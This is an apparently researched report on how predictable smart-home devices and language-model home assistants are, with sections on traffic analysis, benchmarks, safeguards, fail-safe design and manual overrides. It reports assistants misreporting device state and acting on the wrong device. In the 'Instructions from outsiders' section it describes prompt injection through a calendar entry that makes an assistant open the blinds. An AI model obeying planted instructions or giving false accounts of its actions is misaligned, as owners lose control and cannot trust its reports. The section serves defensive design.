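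*BehavIoT* (Hu, Dubois and Choffnes, 2023) modelled the behaviour of a whole home's devices from their network traffic alone. The researchers used timers for messages that repeat at fixed intervals, and state machines with a probability attached to each step for actions that people start and for devices that trigger each other. These fairly simple models covered the vast majority of the behaviour they observed. A household's devices can therefore be highly predictable to a computer watching the network even when they puzzle the people who live there.

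Recent research covers daily routines as well as single switches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes methods that infer people's habits from traffic, including one that can handle missing or out-of-order events caused by device malfunctions. It also cites a comparison in which a decision-tree method classified behaviour better than two kinds of neural network, so simple devices don't seem to need the most elaborate models. However, methods that score well on laboratory recordings may not perform as well in a crowded home, especially after an update changes what a device sends.

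### A list of expected connections

If a maker knows which connections a device needs, the network can block all the others. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set out a way to do this in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), also known as RFC 8520. For a heating controller, it would work like this:

1. The maker writes a file that lists the controller's expected connections, such as one to the maker's server and one to a service that gives the time. The maker signs the file and puts it on a website.
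2. When the controller joins the home network, it sends the web address of this file. It can include the address in its ordinary request to join or in a digital certificate from the factory.
3. A program on the network, called the MUD manager, fetches the file and checks the signature.
4. The manager turns the list into rules for this home. For instance, it replaces "other devices from this maker" with the particular devices the household owns.
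5. The router allows the connections on the list and blocks the rest. The manager fetches the file again from time to time, since an update may need new connections.

Suppose an intruder takes over the heating controller and tells it to flood a bank's website with messages. The bank is not on the list, so the router drops the messages. The intruder's computer isn't on the list either, which may prevent the break-in.

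This works because a heating controller does only a few things. A laptop visits whatever site its user types in, so its maker couldn't write a useful list in advance. The specification is meant for devices with few uses. Hamza and colleagues, in *Clear as MUD* (2018), built a tool that writes the file from a recording of a device's traffic and applied it to 28 consumer devices. A recording is a reasonable first draft, but it is likely to miss a connection the device makes only once a year. If an intruder is already inside, the recording may also include the intruder's connections as if they were normal.

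The list limits where a device may connect but doesn't control what it does over those connections. An intruder who has taken over the maker's server can send harmful commands through a permitted connection, and the list would not have blocked the faulty refrigerator update either. A compromised device could also send the address of another product's less restrictive file, unless the network checks the device's certificate. The scheme also needs support from both the maker and the router. It is still worthwhile for simple devices, because the maker should already know which connections to list.

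### Why most alarms are false

Another approach is to learn a device's normal traffic and raise an alarm when it changes. This could catch an intruder who uses only permitted connections. But ordinary changes are more common than attacks, so many alarms would be false.

Suppose a home has 20 connected devices and a detector that checks each of them once a day. On any day, a device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being under attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of normal days, which sounds excellent. Over a million daily checks, the result is:

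| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (10 checks) | About 10 | About 0 |
| No attack (999,990 checks) | About 10,000 | About 990,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. With 7,300 checks a year, the household gets 73 false alarms annually and a real one about every 14 years, so most people would switch the detector off in the first month.

Cutting false alarms would change this far more than catching the last 1% of attacks would. If the detector raised a false alarm on 1 normal day in 10,000, the family would get about two false alarms in three years, and about one alarm in 11 would be real. Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), concluding that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be.

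The changes *BehavIoT* detected in its own test home included a camera that someone had moved, network outages and faulty devices. An owner might well want to know about all of these, but none was an attack. Updates add to the problem, because one update can change the traffic of every device of the same model on the same night. The maker could publish the expected change beforehand so that the detector can compare the new traffic with it.

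A list of permitted connections avoids much of this trouble, because the router can block an unexpected connection without asking anyone to interpret it. Blocking a connection the device needs may stop it from working properly, but a maker that tests its list can find most of these mistakes before the product reaches a home. When an alarm does need a person, it would be sensible to send it first to the maker or a security company, which can compare thousands of homes, and to the owner only when there is something to do.

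### Whether predictability helps attackers

Regular network traffic is useful to burglars and snoops too. *Closing the Blinds* (2017) tested a sleep monitor, a voice assistant, a security camera and a connected power outlet, and found that changes in each device's traffic revealed what people were doing. The outlet's traffic was easy to interpret because the outlet only turns on and off. Someone who watches such traffic for a few weeks could learn when a family goes to bed and when the house is empty.

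A lock can be predictable to its owner without being less secure, because owners and burglars need different information. The owner needs to know that the door locks at 11 p.m. and that five wrong codes block the keypad for ten minutes. A burglar who knows both facts still doesn't have the code.

A burglar who can try 30 codes an hour would need, on average, nearly two years of continuous guessing to find a random six-digit code, because there are a million possibilities. If the owner used a birthday, it may take an evening. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have followed this principle since. A device's behaviour can therefore be public as long as its keys, passwords and codes are random.

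Random keys don't hide the family's bedtime, however, because the timing of messages reveals it. This information is about how people live, rather than a device rule or a password. One remedy in *Closing the Blinds* is to reshape the traffic. A plug could send a 200-byte message every second, whether or not anyone had touched it, and put any real command in the next message. An observer could then predict the traffic perfectly without learning when anyone used the plug.

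Constant traffic from the plug uses about 17 megabytes a day and adds a delay of up to a second. A camera that sent a constant 2 megabits a second would use about 22 gigabytes a day, which is too much for many connections. Constant traffic would also hide the plug's activity from a detector on the home network, so the owner would have to check the plug's own log instead.

Predictable behaviour can still help an attacker who controls something the device reacts to. In the flat from the previous section, the window opens whenever the room rises above 23 °C. A burglar who knows this can get the window open without its password by taking over the cheap plug that runs the heater and waiting for the room to warm up. Keeping the rule secret would be weak protection, since anyone could work it out by watching the window on a few warm days. A better fix is a rule that keeps the window shut while nobody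 is home, whatever the temperature, which the owner can safely make public.

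## Why language-model assistants vary in what they do

A rule that keeps the window shut while nobody is home does the same thing every time its conditions hold, but a spoken request to a *language-model assistant* may not have the same result each time. These assistants use a large language model, which is software that predicts the next piece of a text, to turn voice or text requests into device commands. Google's Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+ are two examples. They understand far more than the assistants they are replacing, but it can be harder to predict what they will do in response to a given request.

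### Two routes to the kitchen light

When someone says "turn on the kitchen light", an older assistant converts the sound to text and compares the text with patterns its makers prepared, such as "turn on the [device]". The matching pattern determines the action. The assistant looks up "kitchen light" in the owner's list of device names and sends that device the command "on". If no pattern fits, it plays an apology and takes no action.

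Older assistants sometimes misheard people, and many used statistical methods to choose a pattern. But they could choose only from commands that someone had prepared, so the same text generally led to the same command until the maker changed the software.

A language-model assistant combines the request with the maker's instructions, a list of rooms and devices, the recent conversation and any stored preferences into one long text. The model continues this text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn on the kitchen light, it might generate a device number and "turn_on". Ordinary software sends this command to the light and returns the result to the model, which then writes a reply such as "The kitchen light is on".

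Larger requests take more steps, and each step is another chance for two attempts at the same request to diverge. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model assistants from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, includes a request to turn on every kitchen light that is off and set it to 70% brightness. The example kitchen has four lights, one of them part of a ceiling fan. The model searched for the lights, checked each one and sent eight commands, for a total of 13 steps before the reply. It also had to use the command "light.turn_on" for the fan, because a plain "turn_on" would not turn on its light.

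### Random choices and rounding

The model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random, which engineers call *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how often a lower-scoring token wins. If two tokens are the only serious candidates and their scores differ by *d*, the higher one has a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

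where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a kitchen has a ceiling light and a counter light, and the ceiling light's score is higher by 1:

| Temperature | Ceiling light | Counter light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a sampling temperature of 1, an owner who says the same words every evening would get the counter light about twice a week. Randomness makes bedtime stories less repetitive, but it has no obvious use in choosing a lamp.

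At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why they often don't. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

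A server handles many people's requests together in a *batch*. To stay fast, it divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions and slightly changes the tokens' scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and all the text that follows may differ too.

The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests. One user can't see the other requests, so the results look random to that user, as they did with the heating controller whose open-window timer was hidden. Many engineers had blamed this variation on processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got exactly the same result each time.

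The company also sent one open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of the additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

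This source of variation is probably small for a simple lamp command, which may be only 20 or 30 tokens long and rarely involves a near tie. It matters more for models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they act. The remedy also slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software and 42 seconds on the faster of two repeatable versions, although the company had not tried hard to make it fast.

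### Words, names and conversation

A model that always responds the same way to the same input can still surprise its owner, because people rarely repeat themselves exactly. "Turn on the kitchen light", "kitchen light, please" and "it's too dark to cook" are different inputs, and the model may treat them differently. *SMH-Bench* includes clear commands, colloquial ones and ones in which the speaker changes their mind halfway through. Its main results combine all three, so they don't show how much wording alone matters.

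The earlier conversation also affects the result. After "turn off the living-room lights", the assistant can understand "turn them back on" only if it still has the first request. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, reports that Gemini sometimes lost this context until Google corrected the fault in November. Preferences stored before the current conversation can also affect the result. In one *SMH-Bench* task, "time to sleep" should set the humidity to 50% and switch off a small indicator light, because the user once asked for that. A guest who said the same words could not predict these changes.

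Device names can be ambiguous. "The kitchen light" might mean the ceiling light, the counter light or both. Older assistants typically required an exact name or a group that the owner had set up, which was tedious but easy to learn. A language model can guess from the room, the time and the conversation. Its guess is often right, but it may change when the owner adds or renames a lamp.

### A new model overnight

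The maker can also replace the model on its servers without changing any device in the home. In 2026 Google moved everyone in the early-access programme for Gemini for Home to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, which it said would handle complex requests better. Google says in its release notes that new features and fixes will come every couple of weeks and that some take time to reach everyone, so two neighbours with the same speaker may get different results from the same request. Google writes the notes with Gemini's help and says they may need corrections.

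A model that is better on average may be worse at the tasks a particular owner needs. *SMH-Bench* suggests how large the gap could be. When the models had to look up devices for themselves, Qwen3.5-397B completed 77.8% of all tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 79.6%, but on tasks that set up an automation, Qwen3.5-397B completed 69.3% and GPT-5.4 completed 49.3%. A maker that switched from Qwen3.5-397B to GPT-5.4 could announce an improvement, but owners who mainly used the assistant to write automations would find it much worse.

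### How often the assistants succeed

*SMH-Bench* contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes and compares 13 models. The researchers tested each model in two ways. In one, it received a full description of the home and answered once. In the other, it received only a list of rooms and devices and had to look up the rest. A task counted as a success only if the right devices ended up in the right state and nothing else changed. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored:

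| Type of task | Full description | Looking things up |
|---|---|---|
| One simple command | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Several devices, or devices that meet a condition | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Vague requests, such as "the room is too dark" | 72.7% | 92.0% |
| Automations for a later time or event | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Requests that depend on the conversation | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Requests that depend on stored preferences | 88.0% | 86.0% |
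| Questions about the home | 94.0% | 88.0% |

Models did worse in larger homes, mainly on requests involving several devices. When the model looked things up, its score on these requests fell from 95% in small flats with five or six devices to 74% in a home with 135. On simple commands, it fell only from 96% to 93%. A weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 81% to 14% on the requests involving several devices, so a demonstration in a small flat is little evidence of how well an assistant will work in a large house.

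Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, built a simulator in which devices change the room over time, so that an air conditioner takes several minutes to cool it. They tested 18 models on 600 episodes, half of which asked for something impossible, such as switching on a device that the room didn't have. There the assistant had to recognise the problem and explain it. These are the percentages for the strongest model and for the best one that didn't reason at length before acting:

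| Type of request | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 100 | 94 | 98 | 82 |
| Hint, such as "it feels sticky" | 80 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Direct command | 86 | 92 | 84 | 88 |
| Action at a set time | 60 | 100 | 50 | 12 |
| Action when another device finishes | 72 | 92 | 46 | 34 |
| Two devices timed to work together | 56 | 44 | 34 | 32 |

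Scheduling was the hardest kind of request. Each percentage comes from only 50 episodes, so a difference of a few points means little. The scoring was also strict, because a model failed if it got the right result without first checking what was in the room.

Some of GPT-4.1's mistakes on impossible requests would be alarming at home. When someone asked it to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, it turned on the living room heat pump instead. An older assistant would probably have said it couldn't find the device.

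All these models are older than the best ones now on sale, so current assistants may well do better. The most recent scores come from a different test, HomeBench, whose hardest category consists of requests that mix valid and invalid commands for several devices. The best model in the original HomeBench study succeeded on 38% of these requests. The best model in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) scored 89.9% after automatic tuning of its instructions.

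However, these two figures aren't comparable, because the newer one is an F1 score, which combines the share of the assistant's commands that were right with the share of required commands it gave. An assistant that gives four of five required commands and adds one wrong command scores 80%, although its owner would call the request a failure. The same study also tested 25 harder cases, such as responding to a power cut or a cloud outage, and no model scored above 49%.

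Both simulators also used written requests, so their results don't include errors from mishearing. An assistant is likely to make more mistakes in a kitchen with the extractor fan on.

### Five commands in a row

A success rate of 94% for simple commands sounds good, but people give many commands. If failures are independent, the chance that five in a row succeed is

0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73

so more than a quarter of such sequences include a failure. A household that gives 20 commands a day would see about one failure a day.

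Failures may not be independent, though. *SMH-Bench* has 150 simple commands, and a score of 94% means nine failed. The same nine might fail every time, perhaps because they involve a fan with a built-in light, or any command might fail about one time in 17. As with the frost-prone lock, an owner can plan around failures that always affect the same commands, but not around random ones. Only repeating the same tasks can distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same score.

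### The record of Gemini for Home and Alexa+

Most public evidence about the products themselves consists of complaints, praise and announcements. In December 2025 Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who writes about smart homes for The Verge, described an Alexa+ assistant that could not reliably run a coffee-machine routine and gave a different excuse almost every time. Her account covers only one home and one routine, but varying excuses are to be expected from a model that generates its replies, and they would make it harder for an owner to find the fault.

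Google began moving people from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home in late 2025. Steele (2026) writes in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* that the change drew mostly complaints in its first year. In August 2026, TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* reported that users were criticising an update for not fixing "missing and broken features".

Google's later updates suggest some of what had been going wrong. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that in September Google let people combine a music command and a lighting command in one request and fixed a fault in setting alarms. *Gemini for Home is finally learning that 'stop' means stop* (Oberoi, 2026) describes better handling of voice commands in October and faster local control of some lamps through Google's hubs. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands,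 faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports improvements to complex commands and timers in early November, and calls simple tasks such as turning off the bedroom lights "recurring headaches".

By late November, Google had finished speeding up common commands for early-access users. It had also corrected a fault that made Gemini respond that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music. Steele found a Reddit user who had expected the worst from Gemini and was impressed by how quickly it switched lights on and off.

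In the music fault, the assistant gave a false report about the home. The opposite error, confirming that a light is off when it is still on, is worse for someone who has already left the house. Both can happen whenever a model writes its reply without a fresh reading from the device.

None of this is a measurement, and a single user's report is weak evidence whether the user is pleased or angry. Google's own announcement, *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026), promises "faster Gemini performance", and Keverenge's account of the late November update includes no figures for speed or errors. Gemini for Home probably improved during 2026, but an outsider can't tell by how much. Google could settle the question by publishing the share of light commands that leave the right light in the right state. Owners will soon have less choice about using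 Gemini, because Google plans to retire the old Assistant from home devices in August 2027.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep a *fixed path* for common commands. The software first checks whether a request fits a prepared pattern and uses the language model only if it doesn't. Suppose four requests in five take the fixed path and succeed 99.5% of the time, while the rest succeed 94% of the time, as before. The overall success rate is then 98.4%, and the chance of five successes in a row rises from 73% to 92%. The fixed path is also faster. In *SimuHome*, GPT-4.1 took an average of 23 seconds to carry out a direct command, and GPT-5.1 took 79 seconds.

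The drawback is that the owner can't see which path a command will take. "Turn on the kitchen light" might take the fixed path and "get the kitchen light for me" the other, with different results. The maker also has to maintain both paths. Google's April 2026 notes, reposted on jetstream.blog, mention a streamlined way to recognise device commands, which may be something similar.

A second safeguard is to check each command against a *schema*, a list of what each device can do and which values it accepts. In one *SMH-Bench* case, a model found the right water heater and command but left out the amount and temperature of the water. The simulator rejected the command and changed nothing. Missing or empty values made up 46% of the errors the researchers classified for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it looked things up.

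Rejecting an invalid command helps most when the model can try again. Seo and colleagues compared four models on direct commands and found that over 40% of the successful episodes included a recovery from an invalid command. A schema check takes very little time, but it can't detect that a valid command is for the wrong lamp.

For that, the assistant has to ask. How often it should do so depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess and *q* the cost of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when

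*p* × *L* > *q*

If answering a question takes the owner 5 seconds and correcting a wrong choice of lamp takes 10 seconds, the assistant should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong guess unlocks the front door and does harm equivalent to losing an hour of the owner's time, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of error is above about 0.14%.

This rule needs *calibrated confidence*, meaning that when the system gives a 90% chance of being right, it is right about 90% of the time. Current models don't reliably ask at the right times. In the one-answer version of *SMH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 asked an unnecessary question 60 times and acted when it should have asked 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked unnecessarily 14 times and acted when it should have asked 46 times. A household that switched from one to the other would have to get used to a different mix of errors.

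Asking questions also doesn't help much if the model can't use the answers. When Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 ask questions about hints and told it about its failures, its success rate rose from 44% to at most 54%.

Since a model's stated confidence may be wrong, it is safer to require confirmation for a short list of consequential actions, such as unlocking a door, turning on an oven or switching off an alarm, however high that confidence is. Ordinary software should generate the question from the command, so that the owner hears "Unlock the front door?" and not the model's description of the action. The list has to stay short because people who confirm 20 things a day soon say yes without listening. Confirmation is also only one layer of protection. An oven with its own temperature limit is safe even if someone says yes to the wrong question.

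Scheduled actions need a different kind of check, because nobody finds out about a mistake until later. In *SimuHome*, as on many real platforms, the scheduler confirms only that it has stored a plan, not that the plan will work. The assistant can therefore truthfully reply that it has scheduled the dishwasher, but the dishwasher may still fail to run.

Seo and colleagues suggest trying the plan in a simulator first. Their simulator can run through hours of household time quickly and always gives the same result for the same actions. When they only asked GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules, it repaired at most 18.5% of its failures to start one device when another finished, and none of its failures to time two devices together. When it was notified immediately that a scheduled command had failed, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases across the three kinds of scheduling.

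The researchers note that this is an upper limit, because no real system can know in advance that a command will fail. A simulator also has to match the home, and it won't include the person who unloads the dishwasher halfway through or opens the window that the flat's heating rules depend on. Rehearsal is worth the extra seconds for a plan that will run overnight, but not for switching a lamp on or off.

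The last remedy is to read back the device's true state. After sending "on", the software checks whether the lamp is on and bases its reply on the result. *SMH-Bench* scores the looking-up tests in much the same way, by comparing the home's state before and after instead of relying on the model's account of what it did. Reading back the state catches false reports whatever their cause, so it probably gives the most benefit for the effort of all these measures.

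Timing can still cause errors. GPT-4.1 sometimes told lights to fade in over two or three seconds, and *SimuHome* checked them before they had reached the right brightness. Waiting three seconds raised GPT-4.1's score on hints from 44% to 62%. Some devices also can't report their state. A fan controlled by infrared remote may never send anything back, so the assistant can honestly say only that it sent the command.

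### Instructions from outsiders

An assistant that reads email, calendar entries or web pages receives text that strangers wrote. The model gets this text together with the owner's request and may follow instructions in the text as if the owner had given them. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to open the blinds, an owner who asks about tomorrow's appointments could find that the blinds have opened. The owner can't foresee this because they may never have read the entry.

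Better models may be tricked this way less often, but limiting what the assistant can do is more dependable. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their assistant a restricted set of tools, an access token that the owner could revoke at any time and no access to critical devices. When they asked it for information from a part of the system it wasn't allowed to use, it kept trying with the tools it had and failed.

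These limits make an assistant less useful, since one that can't control the door lock can't let in a plumber. A maker could keep more of the convenience by applying the limits only after the assistant reads a message from outside. The assistant could then still answer questions and switch lamps on and off, but it would need the owner's confirmation before operating a lock, an oven or an alarm.

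## Limits, fallbacks and manual override

An oven with its own temperature limit stays safe whatever a language-model assistant tells it to do, as long as the assistant can't change the limit. Other devices can also use a simple part to prevent certain actions by more complicated software. Their owners can then rely on those actions never happening, even though they can't predict everything the software will do.

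### A part that software can't overrule

A *thermal cut-out* breaks an electrical circuit when the temperature gets too high. In a thermal fuse, a small pellet melts and releases a spring, which separates two contacts. The fuse works only once and then needs replacing. Another type uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, so it can close again after cooling. Current reaches the heating element through the cut-out, so when the cut-out opens, the heater stops, even if the app, the assistant and the thermostat are all signalling it to heat.

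The cut-out must be independent of the parts it guards against, because if it relied on the thermostat's sensor or the heater's software, one fault could disable both. Network features can introduce such faults. In November 2024, Govee recalled about 512,500 smart heaters in the United States. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024), a notice from the US consumer safety regulator, attributes the overheating and fire risk to wireless control features. It lists 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires.

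A working cut-out prevents only the harm it was designed to prevent. *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths Associated with Electric Room/Space Heaters* (Lee, 2019) describes tests on a portable heater from a home where someone had died of overheating. The heater's cut-out tripped when the air entering the heater reached 48 to 50 °C, and it stayed open until someone unplugged the heater. But in a partly open test chamber, that air stayed at about 43 °C for two hours without tripping either the cut-out or the thermostat.

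Arthur Lee identified five people, four of them small children, who died in rooms overheated by heaters that seemed to be working normally. The safety standards for these heaters covered fire and electric shock, but not dangerously hot rooms. A toddler can't switch the heater off or leave, so a heater in a child's bedroom also needs a limit on room temperature.

### Checking a command before it runs

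A room temperature limit is harder to enforce because a hot heater keeps warming the room after it switches off. The device has to act before the room reaches the limit. The *Simplex architecture* is designed to do this. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that might contain errors and a slow one that is proven correct. The computer runs the fast program, checks that its output is in order, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late, so the list always ends up sorted.

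It is often impossible to check whether a command to a physical device is correct in this way. The monitor checks instead whether the device could still recover after carrying it out. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in an *allowed* state, since it hasn't hit the wall, but it can't stop in time. In a *recoverable* state, the simple controller can keep the device within its limits from then on. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking *b*, this means

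*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

The monitor repeats the following steps many times a second in a car, or perhaps once a minute in a heater:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state that the command could lead to before the monitor can step in again.
3. If that state is recoverable, the device carries out the command.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The monitor hands control back once the device is well within its limits.

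### A bedroom that stays below 28 °C

Suppose an oil-filled heater must never warm a child's bedroom above 28 °C. The complex controller learns the family's habits and accepts commands from a voice assistant. The simple controller can only switch the heater off. The maker has measured these (invented) values:

| | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Rate of rise at full power | 0.5 °C a minute |
| Time between checks | 1 minute |
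| Switching delay | 0.5 minutes |
| Further rise from the hot oil after switching off | 1.5 °C |
| Sensor reads too low by | 0.5 °C |

If the monitor allows heating now, it can't stop it for up to a minute and a half, during which the room could warm by 0.75 °C. Adding the heat in the oil and the sensor error gives a margin of 2.75 °C. The monitor can therefore allow heating only while the reading is at or below 25.25 °C:

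| Reading | Highest possible room temperature | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24.0 °C | 26.75 °C | Allow heating |
| 25.0 °C | 27.75 °C | Allow heating |
| 25.5 °C | 28.25 °C | Switch off |

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general form of this calculation, in which the margin depends on the fastest rate of change and the length of a time step.

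If the assistant mishears "twenty-one" as "thirty-one", the parents get a warmer room than they wanted, but the heater can't take it past 28 °C. The parents can predict this limit even though they couldn't have predicted the mistake. The limit might not hold if the sun is warming the room, because switching off the heater won't cool it, or if a very small room warms faster than the maker assumed.

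The margin also makes the heater less useful, since it can't hold the room at 26 °C even though that would be safe. A fan heater stores much less heat. If it added only 0.2 °C after switching off, the threshold would rise to 26.55 °C. The better a maker knows which states are recoverable, the less the monitor has to intervene. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) identifies this as a general constraint on Simplex designs.

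Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the approach on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor and simple controller ran in an isolated part of the rover's computer, without internet access. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another run, the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it completed the course. These were demonstrations on one course, so they don't show how often the monitor would fail.

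*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly aims to limit the authority of more complex AI controllers rather than verify them fully. This suits makers who replace a language model every few months because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again when the complex controller changes.

### A door lock in a fire and in a burglary

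Switching off is usually the right response for a heater, but not for every device. When it fails, a *fail-safe* device goes into a state that protects people, a *fail-secure* device goes into a state that keeps intruders out, and a *fail-operational* device keeps doing its essential job.

For electronic locks, NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, defines the first two terms by what happens on the outside of the door when the power fails. A fail-safe lock unlocks and a fail-secure lock stays locked. The inside of the door matters just as much:

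| Without power | In a fire | In a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked on both sides | People can leave, and firefighters can enter | A burglar who cuts the power can walk in |
| Locked on both sides | People inside may be trapped | The burglar stays out |
| Locked outside, but the inside handle always works | People can leave, but firefighters need a key or tools | The burglar stays out |

The last design is the best for most front doors. iDigHardware's *FAQs about Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) also distinguishes free exit from free entry, and reports that fail-secure hardware is much more common where the lock doesn't affect people leaving. With this design, though, a lodger who comes home during a power cut with only a phone is still locked out, and so is a neighbour trying to reach a child inside. A mechanical key solves the lodger's problem but helps the neighbour only if they have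 a copy.

In many battery-powered house locks, the bolt stays where the motor left it when the battery runs out, so the door neither locks nor unlocks. The owner can't tell from the label "fail-safe" or "fail-secure" what will happen. It would be more useful if the maker described how the lock works from each side of the door when the battery is empty.

Some devices have no safe way to stop. An aircraft can't shut down in mid-air, so the Boeing 777 has a second, simpler flight controller based on one Boeing developed for the 747. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the simpler one can handle. A refrigerator could similarly run its compressor on a basic thermostat if its main computer stops responding. The extra parts cost money, so a backup makes most sense where stopping would do harm.

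### Doing less when something fails

A *fallback* is the reduced behaviour a device adopts when a part, a service or its main controller fails. A well-designed heating controller could have several:

| What has failed | What still works | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| The internet connection | The dial and the stored schedule | Control from outside the home, weather forecasts |
| The scheduling software | A basic thermostat that holds 18 °C | The schedule |
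| The room sensor | A separate pipe thermostat that starts the boiler at 5 °C | A comfortable house |

Each fallback does less than the one before it but is easier to predict. The controller should display which one is running. Otherwise, an owner who finds the house at 18 °C on a cold evening may change settings that no longer have any effect.

Voice control can also have a local fallback. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* describes a system that handles common commands through a fixed path, like the one in the previous section, and uses a language model for the rest. Owners can run both on computers at home and keep the model away from critical devices. If the model runs in the cloud, "turn on the kitchen light" can still work during a cloud outage, but "it's dark in the kitchen" may not, because it needs the model.

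Makers also have to decide what a device does when the power comes back. A portable heater should stay off until someone presses a button, since a blanket may have fallen on it. A heating controller should restart by itself, because there may be nobody home to restart it. Lamps are less dangerous, but it is unpleasant if they all come on at three in the morning. A device that needs the internet to set its clock may also run its heating schedule at the wrong hours, so it would be better for it to hold a constant temperature until the clock is set. Owners can find out what most devices do by switching off the power for a minute.

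### What makes an override real

A manual override lets a person take control from the automation. Some buttons look like overrides but don't work as one:

| A real override | On a heater | An imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Is physical or local | A switch on the heater cuts the current | An app button depends on the maker's servers |
| Takes effect at once | The element loses power as the switch clicks | The command waits until the current programme ends |
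| Persists | The heater stays off until a person turns it on | A schedule turns it on again ten minutes later |
| Shows who is in control | The display reads "off by hand" | The display looks the same in both cases |

People also need to be able to find the override in an emergency. Tesla's front doors normally open with an electronic button and have a mechanical lever for when the power fails. Kovac (2026), in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, describes an owner whose Model 3 caught fire after a head-on collision. The electronic controls failed, the owner couldn't find the manual release, and they escaped through a rear window. Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths in crashes where a Tesla's doors wouldn't open, although this doesn't establish how many would have survived with a more obvious lever. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator declined to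 open a defect investigation but began considering a rule requiring a "robust and obvious" way out of every car.

An override that persists can be dangerous if the owner forgets about it. Someone who turns the heating off by hand in November and goes away in January may come home to burst pipes. The manual setting should therefore override the schedule but not the frost protection. Similarly, the switch on a heater should let a person turn the heater off at any time but not let them bypass the thermal cut-out.

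### Handing over control in an F-16

Military aviation offers better evidence on overrides than household devices do. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called out three times, but the student couldn't respond. The system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

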